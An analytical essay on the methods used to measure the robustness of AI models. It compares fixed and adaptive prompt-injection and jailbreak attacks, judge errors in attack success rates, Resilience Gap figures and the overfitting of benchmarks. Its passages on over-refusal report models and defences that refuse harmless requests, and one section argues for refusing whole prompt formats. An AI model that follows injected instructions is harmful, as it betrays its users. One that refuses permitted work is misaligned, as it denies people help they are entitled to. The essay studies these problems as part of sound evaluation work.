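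The test also contains pictures that no classifier should be expected to get right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the model that had scored 73.71%, and in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* they examined the 2,629 altered pictures (out of 10,000) that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed the class on its label. On 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the classifier. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

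Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set. The estimate is based on only three raters, all from the research team, and assumes that people would correctly label every picture that the model did. If it is roughly correct, a classifier that scored close to 100% would have to agree with labels that people reject, which would be a reason to suspect that it had been tuned to the test.

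Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, raise a different objection, that AutoAttack's changes to images are unrealistically easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, their simple detectors missed at most 7% of the images altered by AutoAttack, but between 41% and 55% of those altered by two other attacks. Ranking defences by AutoAttack may therefore reward resistance to attacks that a practical system would catch anyway. But the detectors were tested only on fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, so this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for many of the broken defences.

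### Exact success and judged success

In the image tests, a program can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the classifier's output with the label and measuring the size of the change to the image. Every counted success therefore meets the stated definition, and further searching can only add successes that also meet it.

Suppose 40 of 100 pictures have an adversarial example within the bound, so the true robust accuracy is 60%. One attack finds 25 of them, another finds 33, and together they find 36. These results give robust accuracy estimates of 75%, 67% and 64%. All three are too high, and the lowest is the closest to the truth. A tester can therefore try as many attacks as is practical and report the lowest estimate.

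Researchers can sometimes establish both an upper and a lower bound on the true value. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The classifier also came with a mathematical proof that no attack could reduce its robust accuracy below 93.32%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points.

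Exact checking also lets researchers grade the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a framework that ranks attacks by how close they come to the smallest successful change found by any tested method. A developer who chose a weak attack to get a flattering result would be easier to catch, because the attack would rank poorly on other models.

None of this holds when a fallible judge decides which attacks succeeded. Suppose an attacker could achieve 20 of 100 harmful goals. A short search achieves 12, and the judge wrongly counts 3 more as successes, for an ASR of 15%. A much longer search achieves 19, and the judge wrongly counts 30 more, for an ASR of 49%. The attack has improved, but the ASR has gone from 5 points too low to 29 points too high. The tester could not tell from the ASR alone when it passed the true value of 20%.

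Taking the worst result over many attacks, as AutoAttack does, is therefore sound when successes can be checked exactly, but risky when a judge decides whether an attack succeeded. To benefit from a stronger attack, a tester also has to verify more of the successes it produces.

A defence can also benefit from the judge's errors. Suppose attacks succeed on half of all goals, and a developer adds a filter that blocks every response the judge would flag. The measured ASR falls to zero, but if the judge misses 16% of harmful responses, attacks still succeed on 8% of goals. A developer could build such a filter without meaning to cheat, by using the same classifier as the benchmark because it was the best available.

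### Whether there is anything exact to measure

This last problem is part of a wider argument in Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences. They argue that even the image problem, with its exact definition and simple bound, remains largely unsolved, and that research on language models has taken on problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

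They say that "harmful" output has no formal definition, and that using another language model to judge it makes the definition circular. There is also no useful equivalent of the perturbation bound used for images. An altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat for the attack to show a weakness, but a model should not give dangerous help however the request is worded. Attackers may therefore write anything, so it is unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the user has just supplied has arguably revealed no weakness.

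Rando and colleagues add that automated searches work poorly on text, and cite research from 2024 in which people found better attacks than software did. Automated attackers may have improved since then. If people still find better attacks, chatbots have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and a low ASR under automated attacks is weaker evidence of what a determined person could do.

One reply is that a test doesn't need a universal definition of harm. The bank in the earlier example has a definite quantity to estimate because its written policy is the criterion. But the policy doesn't limit what attackers can write, so a low attack success rate still applies only to the attacks tested.

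Some attacks on language models do have checkable results. In prompt injection, a program can often check whether the model carried out a hidden instruction, such as one to send a payment. Rando and colleagues include prompt injection among the fields where success is hard to define. That seems right for the field as a whole, but a benchmark with a fixed list of unwanted actions can define success well enough to avoid most judging errors. The important distinction is whether success is checked by a program or judged, not whether the attack involves pictures or text.

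The position paper's title is also stronger than its argument, because progress can occur even when it is hard to track. The drop in prompt-injection success between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is evidence of progress against at least one set of attackers. Rando and colleagues do establish that nobody can yet state how far such progress extends to other attackers, whereas a proof can show this for a digit classifier.

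### Prompt injection under fixed and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on language models that use tools. It tests seven existing defences and an undefended model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Programmed checks determine whether the model carried out the injected task. The fixed attacks use the benchmark's own templates, while the adaptive attacks revise their text based on how the defended system responds.

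For each defence, the researchers took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate across the defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best on the fixed attacks. He and colleagues credit *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), a paper on jailbreaks, with showing that adaptive attacks can overturn results from fixed tests.

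The direction of the gap is believable, but its size is uncertain because the two tests differed in more than adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take far more resources to run, so the researchers used only 40 of these cases, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If attacks of any kind work better on those 40, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. The results for the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases should already exist, so this would be easy to check.

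Picking the best of several attacks also inflates the result more in a small test. Suppose six attacks all have a true success rate of 32%. If their errors are independent, the best of the six will score about 41% on average over 40 cases, but only about 35% over 420. The attacks share the same cases, so their errors probably overlap and the inflation is smaller. An attacker who revises an injection also gets several attempts at each case, while one using a template gets a single attempt. Some of the extra successes might have come from retrying alone.

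### Tuning or a weak test

A gap between fixed and adaptive results can arise in two ways. The developer may have fitted the defence to the known attacks, or the known attacks may simply be weaker than an attacker who studies the defence. Two imaginary defences show why the gap alone can't settle the matter:

| | Known fixed attacks | New fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 60% | 80% |
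| Defence X | 5% | 40% | 45% |
| Defence Y | 5% | 7% | 45% |

Both defences have a gap of 40 percentage points between known and adaptive attacks, but they differ in the middle column. This column covers attacks written after the defences were complete, by people who had not studied either one. These attacks work as well on the undefended model as the known attacks do. Defence X fails against most of them, so it has learned little beyond the known attacks. Defence Y copes with them and fails only when an attacker targets it specifically. Its 5% attack success rate was a fair measure of how often careless attackers succeed, but it understated how often determined ones do.

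This comparison requires all three columns to use the same cases, the same number of attempts and the same criterion for success. The undefended model also needs to take every test, because a rise that appears without the defence too is not evidence of tuning. The new attacks should vary in style. If they are rewordings of the known ones, a defence that recognises only the familiar pattern could pass both tests.

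Even the result for Defence X would not prove that its developer was optimising for a score, because the known attacks may have been the only training data available. To call it a Goodhart effect in the sense used earlier, we would need evidence that someone selected or trained the defence for its score, such as a record of the versions they tried and the results they used to choose one.

Some of the real cases provide more of this evidence than others. The classifier that hid its gradients is the clearest example of fitting, because its designers set out to defeat a type of attack instead of removing the errors that the attack exploited. The re-test of "ensemble everything everywhere" shows that AutoAttack was too weak, but not whether anyone had tuned the defence to AutoAttack. The small drops for adversarially trained classifiers, such as the one from 47.0% to 44.0%, seem to come from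 ordinary weakness in the earlier tests.

The June 2026 study reports no results on new fixed attacks, so it can't separate the two explanations either. He and colleagues do give a reason to suspect fitting, which is that many defences learn to recognise injected text from a few handwritten templates and miss the same instruction in other words. To avoid this, they trained their own defence against an automated attacker rewarded for variety as well as success. They report average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models under six adaptive attacks, with no single attack reaching 10%. These results are much better than the older defences', but the people who built the defence also ran the tests, and almost all of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had passed adaptive tests by their own developers.

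## Lower scores through refusal or failure to understand

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of 0%. More attempts, adaptive attacks and expert review of every response would not change that rate, because there are no successful attacks to find. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe".

A program that refuses every request isn't robust, even though no attack on it succeeds, because robustness means keeping to intended behaviour, and developers intend their chatbots to answer harmless requests. Refusing too often also lowers a system's attack success rate, though by less. So does failing to understand the attack prompt, since a confused reply is rarely harmful.

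### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", meaning stop a program. Testers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. One common benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 similarly worded requests that are harmful. Another, OR-Bench, consists mainly of harmless requests that look unsafe.

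Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for both over-refusal and unsafe answers. These are five of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
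| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama refused fourteen times as many harmless requests as Qwen, though the last column alone makes the two look about equally good. One of the harmless requests Llama refused was for help with a website about freedom of speech. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

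Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there could still be a moderate relationship in either direction. The models' developers also trained them in different ways, so we can't infer from the correlation what happens when one developer makes one model more cautious.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester picks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks under each of two defences. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer could make the defences look better by reporting only the first result, which would still be accurate.

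The measured refusal rate also depends on whether the tester includes the filters around the model. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. The product's filters hand some requests to an older model, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions had no such handoff. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three findings can be true, because most people rarely ask about those subjects.

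Developers sometimes accept that their safeguards will block some harmless uses. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and expects this to happen, although less often than with Fable 5's filters at launch. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can interfere with harmless use. An ASR for either product should therefore come with an over-refusal rate for the same product, including its filters.

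### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons compares each system's responses under attack with its responses to plain requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced this comparison in an early version of the benchmark and called the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

A positive gap means the attacks made the system less safe. Version 1.0, published in October 2026, uses the same definition. Its judge gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it materially helps someone carry out that behaviour. A response is unsafe if either rating is 2 (for privacy and sexual content, only the second rating counts). Refusals, vague answers and replies that miss the point can therefore count as safe.

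Maple and colleagues chose popular open-weight models based on recent downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. Ten models qualified, but two became unavailable before testing finished. This left three models with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. The researchers sent the 264 seed prompts as single messages, so the attacker could not respond to the model's replies. They ran twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge could not handle the results of the other.

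Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. This average describes neither size class well. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if every model had equal weight, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. The 2025 version found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The drop since then isn't evidence that models improved, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

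The gap also varied between kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Maple and colleagues explain that models most reliably refuse plain requests about violent crime or weapons, so an attack has more refusals to overcome. The plain-request figures come from small samples. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three of 192 responses, from 24 prompts given to eight models.

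Under attack, all eleven rates were between 14.78% and 22.66%, a much narrower range than for plain requests. The attacks may have removed the refusals that had made the rates differ between harms. But the rates would also converge if the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of oddly formatted responses for every kind of harm.

### Fewer unsafe answers under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when the same requests were worded plainly.

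A negative gap doesn't make a model harder to exploit, because attackers can always send the plain request. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests and 6% of disguised ones. An attacker who knows this will skip the disguise and succeed 12% of the time. But MLCommons bases its jailbreak grade on the rate under attack, relative to a reference system, so it would use the 6% to grade this model. The benchmark grades performance on plain requests separately, so a reader needs both grades.

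Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but say they can't distinguish between them from their results. The models may have refused because they recognised the attack's form, whatever request it contained, or they may have failed to decode the request. The judge may also have failed to decode harmful responses and counted them as safe.

Some attacks require the model to decipher a request before it can answer, and failure to do so is a familiar problem in attack research. A weak model misunderstands the request and gives a harmless reply, while a more capable one understands it and may comply unless its safety training covered that kind of disguise. This might explain why encoding attacks produced unsafe responses at most 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and template attacks. It seems less likely to explain the negative gaps, because the models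 with those gaps belong to the larger class and the smaller models had large positive gaps. Results for each model under each kind of attack could help settle this, but MLCommons hasn't published them.

The judge's high error rates make the third explanation plausible too, especially if the judge makes different mistakes on plain and disguised requests. Chance may also play a part. Each model gave only 264 responses to plain requests, so a rate of 11% has a margin of sampling error of nearly four percentage points either way. A negative gap of two or three points could disappear in a second run.

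### Separating form from content

Maple and colleagues suggest that future work could test separately for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form and those triggered by the harmful request inside it. The test prompts are easy to make because a jailbreak often consists of a reusable template and a replaceable request, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes. A tester can put a harmless request into the same template and see whether the model still refuses.

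This gives a two-by-two design, with harmful and harmless requests in plain and attack-like form. Suppose that a tester sends 100 requests of each type to three imaginary models:

| Requests and responses | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain: unsafe answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, attack-like: unsafe answers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, plain: useful answers | 97 | 97 | 97 |
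| Harmless, attack-like: useful answers | 94 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless, attack-like: refusals | 4 | 85 | 3 |

All three models have an ASR of 5% and a Resilience Gap of −5 points. They also answer plain harmless requests equally well, so an ordinary over-refusal test wouldn't distinguish them. Model A understands the attack-like prompts and responds to the requests in them. Model B refuses nearly anything in that form. Model C rarely refuses but gives irrelevant replies because it can't follow the prompt. A more capable successor to Model C might understand the same attack and comply.

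The design works best if the harmless requests have known answers, so that a program can check whether the model understood them. The design can't rule out judging errors on the harmful requests. To check for those errors, somebody has to read a sample of the responses, including any in code or an unusual format.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests because of their form. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on jailbreaks that had often worked on it, paired with safe responses. Its ASR on a separate set of jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but its refusal rate rose from 22.4% to 83.8% on harmless requests in jailbreak form and from 4.5% to 32.0% on plain harmless requests. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless requests had a much smaller effect, so the jailbreak examples must have caused most of the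 increase.

Gupta and colleagues then alternated the jailbreaks with harmless requests in the same style. The ASR was 5.1%, and the two refusal rates were 49.0% and 14.3%. This kept most of the reduction in ASR, although the model still refused far more than it had before training. The version that refuses 83.8% of harmless lookalikes would rank above this one on a leaderboard based on ASR.

### The price of a lower score

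*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) calculated how much protection three defences give for each harmless request they refuse. It tested them on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The "self-reminder" adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. "Spotlighting" marks off the user's message and tells the model to treat it as data. The layered defence combines the two and has the model check its own response before releasing it.

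An attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 goals from HarmBench, and the researchers measured false refusals on XSTest's 250 safe requests. They calculated the ratios for Qwen by dividing the fall in ASR by the rise in false refusals. The ratios for Llama come from applying the same calculation to their results.

| Defence | Qwen: false refusals | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: ratio | Llama: false refusals | Llama: ASR | Llama: ratio |
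|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 74.3% | – | 8.0% | 47.7% | – |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 60.3% | 11.7 | 22.8% | 16.3% | 2.1 |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 56.7% | 6.3 | 13.6% | 31.3% | 2.9 |
| Layered | 19.6% | 45.0% | 2.9 | 25.6% | 11.7% | 2.0 |

On Qwen, ASR fell by 11.7 points for each added percentage point of false refusal with the self-reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the layered defence. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that further gains in robustness bring increasingly large rises in false refusal. Going from spotlighting to the layered defence lowers ASR by only 1.6 points for each further point of false refusal.

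The self-reminder's ratio of 11.7 is fragile because it depends on only three more false refusals than with no defence, 27 instead of 24. Two more would have cut the ratio to 7.0. On Llama, spotlighting has the best ratio and the self-reminder is barely better than the layered defence, so the ranking on Qwen may not apply to other models. The refusal rate with no defence is also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44% of harmless requests on XSTest, far below the 9.6% in this study, but the two teams ran the model with different settings and may have counted refusals differently.

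On XSTest, the layered defence raised refusals of safe requests by 10 points on Qwen and 17.6 on Llama. Refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.5 points on each model, which could be chance. Bayoumi and colleagues argue from this small change that the defence doesn't refuse indiscriminately. But the models already refused most of the harmful requests, so those refusals had little room to rise. The defence made both models worse at telling safe from harmful requests on this test.

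The researchers also attribute most of the false refusals to the changes made to the prompt and few to the final check, which is right for Llama but not for Qwen. Qwen's false refusals rose from 24 without the defence to 49 with it. The check caused 16 of those 49, so it accounts for most of the increase, and the changes to the prompt added only about nine.

A ratio of percentage points is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. Suppose a service using Qwen receives 1,000 harmless requests like those in XSTest for every 100 goals that attackers pursue. The layered defence would stop about 29 of the attacks and refuse 100 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack does and how easily a refused user can get help elsewhere.

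### The case for refusing known formats

Refusing a known attack format may give real protection and inconvenience few honest users. Few people have a legitimate reason to send a chatbot a request in cipher along with an instruction to ignore its rules, and many attackers copy published jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues think refusing such prompts may improve resilience "with minimal impact on socially beneficial capabilities". A bank's chatbot, for example, could probably refuse all role-play without annoying its customers.

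This argument is weaker for general-purpose chatbots. The most successful attacks in the MLCommons test used role-play, templates and structured formats, which people also use for fiction, games and office work. Encoding tricks are rarer in ordinary use, but they were among the least successful attacks. Refusing the formats that ordinary users need least may therefore also do the least to stop attacks.

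A filter may also learn a cruder rule than its developer intended. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that prompt injection filters flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "ignore". Some legitimate work requires the model to read whole jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime*, for example, used a language model to split jailbreaks into templates and requests, a task that a model like Model B would probably refuse.

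Refusing prompts because of their format counts as robustness if the threat model covers only people who reuse known formats and the system is meant to refuse those formats. It is fitting to the test if the developer presents the low ASR as evidence about attackers who can change the format. Attacks in new formats can help distinguish robustness from fitting to the test, as in the earlier example of Defences X and Y. A tester should also count how often real users write harmless messages in the refused formats.

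*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides some evidence on how refusal by form carries over to other attacks. It describes WildJailbreak, a dataset with harmful and harmless requests in both plain and attack-like form, and compares models trained on different parts of it:

| Safety training | ASR on WildJailbreak's test set | Harmless attack-like requests refused | ASR on older public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
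| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

The model trained only on harmful requests had the lowest ASR on jailbreaks made in the same way as its training data, but a much higher ASR than the third model on jailbreaks from another source. It may also have trained on fewer examples, which could explain part of the difference. On XSTest, the two models refused 10.0% and 8.8% of the safe requests, so a tester using only XSTest to measure over-refusal would have found little difference between them.

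## Repeated scoring on the same benchmark

A research community can overfit a benchmark even if nobody trains on it. Overfitting means fitting the chance features of one set of examples along with the general pattern, so that results look better on those examples than on new ones. Suppose many teams score their attacks on AdvBench. Each team keeps the versions that score well and publishes if its best attack beats earlier papers. Other teams then build on the published attacks. Because teams select by AdvBench score at every step, the surviving attacks are partly those that happen to suit the benchmark's 520 requests. An author who reports the best of several settings does the same thing on a small scale.

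*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises researchers to keep test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, a precaution researchers never took with AdvBench. If they repeatedly use test data to pick the model with the fewest errors, that model's error rate will look lower than it is.

### The best of fifty equal attacks

Suppose 50 teams each propose an attack, and every attack has a true success rate of 50%. Each team scores its attack on its own random sample of 100 goals. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed results is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best attack should score about 61%. That is 11 points higher than it would average on new goals, even though no team has done anything wrong.

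The inflation depends on the number of goals:

| Goals per test | Standard error (points) | Expected inflation for the best of 50 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 16 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 520 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items, and finds little cause for concern with sets of that size when researchers evaluate all their models at once. Attack benchmarks have hundreds of items, and many papers use only 50 or 100 of them.

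In practice the teams would probably share one list of prompts. An easy list would raise all 50 scores together, so it wouldn't affect which attack scored highest. If this shared effect accounted for three-quarters of the variance, the variation specific to each attack would have a standard error of only 2.5 points, and the highest score would be about 5.6 points too high on average.

Sharing prompts also makes the remaining inflation harder to detect. If an attack scores highest partly because the prompts happened to suit it, another team testing it on the same prompts will get a similarly inflated score, whereas a separate sample would probably reveal the inflation. Teams can also learn from published results which requests on the list are easiest to get a model to answer, and design their next attacks accordingly.

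### What each score gives away

In this example, the teams designed their attacks before seeing any scores. For k attacks and n randomly drawn goals, a standard result then limits the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε:

P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 100 goals and 50 attacks, we can be 95% confident that no score is off by more than 19.5 percentage points. With 5,000 attacks, this limit rises only to 24.7 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attacks.

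This guarantee fails when researchers see one score before designing the next attack, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Each score reveals some information about the test data, and researchers can combine this information across scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) give an extreme example in *The Ladder*, from prediction competitions where contestants guess hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined guesses would be right about 61% of the time on the leaderboard and 50% of the time on any other data. For k submissions and n labels, this gap grows with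 √(k/n), much faster than in the non-adaptive case.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reduces what each submission reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so most submissions reveal only that they weren't much better. Suppose the margin is 5 points and an attack author's best score is 60%. If a new version scored 63%, the leaderboard would still show 60%. If it scored 66%, the leaderboard would show 65%.

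With this margin, the displayed score can change only about 20 times, however many versions the author submits. This limits the number of possible feedback sequences, and so how much later submissions can depend on the test data. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee better than (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

Withholding scores matters more than rounding them. Blum and Hardt's practical version shows a score almost exactly, but only when it beats the previous best by more than about one standard error. It still resisted a majority-vote trick that they had adapted to it. The drawback is that contestants never learn how most of their submissions did.

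The Ladder would help less with attack benchmarks, for two reasons. First, research teams read each other's papers, which makes them similar to a single contestant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed in that case grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Second, the benchmarks are public, so an attack author sees the verdict on every request, which gives far more information than a percentage score. For 100 requests, there are 101 possible scores but 2^100 possible lists of verdicts.

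### New tests for old image classifiers

These results describe the worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, investigated what had happened after almost a decade of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions, and re-tested models from the whole period.

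Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the simplest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the gap between them grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. If the later models had gained their lead by fitting the old test, the gap should have shrunk. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

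Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. They made three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures, varying only how consistently paid workers had matched each picture to its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. This seemingly minor choice could therefore explain the whole drop. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by a similar amount. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* describes a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle that found little overfitting. Its comparison was cleaner because the organisers held fresh test data from the same source.

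Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models. For each of eight models on five tasks, they chose the best of 30 settings once using the test data and once using separate data. Using the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. Only 2 of the 40 rankings changed when they tuned every model on the test data, but 18 changed when they tuned only one model that way.

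Reusing a test set therefore doesn't have to ruin it, and rankings may remain useful even when absolute scores are too high. Blum and Hardt suggest this is partly because researchers who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary training methods produce too few substantially different models for anyone to exploit chance features of the test set.

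### Why attack benchmarks may fare worse

Attack benchmarks lack several of these protections. They are much smaller, and each response usually has only two possible verdicts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when it has many classes, such as ImageNet's thousand.

Researchers often tune only their own attack, so the comparisons in attack papers may also resemble the unfair comparison in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment more than the fair one. Even a small advantage can matter because, as *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues, an improvement earns credit on a leaderboard only if it changes the ranking. Luck is most likely to decide the order when two attacks have similar scores.

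Repeated selection can also favour attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful. Testing on new requests would reveal overfitting to the original list, but not overfitting to the judge if the same judge scored them. To repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment on AdvBench, researchers would therefore need both new requests and careful human labels.

However, published attacks often differ by tens of points, which is more than luck would normally produce among 50 equally effective attacks. Overfitting to the list better explains a narrow lead than a gap of 40 points.

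### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can have the same problem even if its test data keeps changing. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking visitors to vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models there and did not have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

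*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a company could gain by submitting several versions of a model to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also includes a simulation but reports its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

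LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test several variants, that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimates that choosing among 50 tests with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. The estimate fits the calculation for the 50 equal attacks, where a standard error of 5 points also made the best attack look 11 points better than it was.

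A company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, so the overlapping margins don't refute the criticism. The operators are right that new votes remove the luck, but if a company picks the variant whose style visitors like best, new visitors will probably like it too, and the score will stay high whether or not the model is more useful. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the operators' first reply didn't address the central issue, which was that companies could test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. LMArena later planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

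Attack authors can also try many versions in private. Because AdvBench's requests stay the same, it has no equivalent of the new votes that can correct a lucky score.

### How many datasets it takes to top a ranking

A developer can go further and train on the test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place in a ranking that combines many. They treat datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter. They studied two benchmarks of general ability, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and took the median over all the models that a developer might want to promote:

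| How the ranking combines scores | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of datasets against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. It is harder to rig than the mean score because a huge gain on one dataset counts for no more than coming first there. However, adding or removing a model can change how the others rank.

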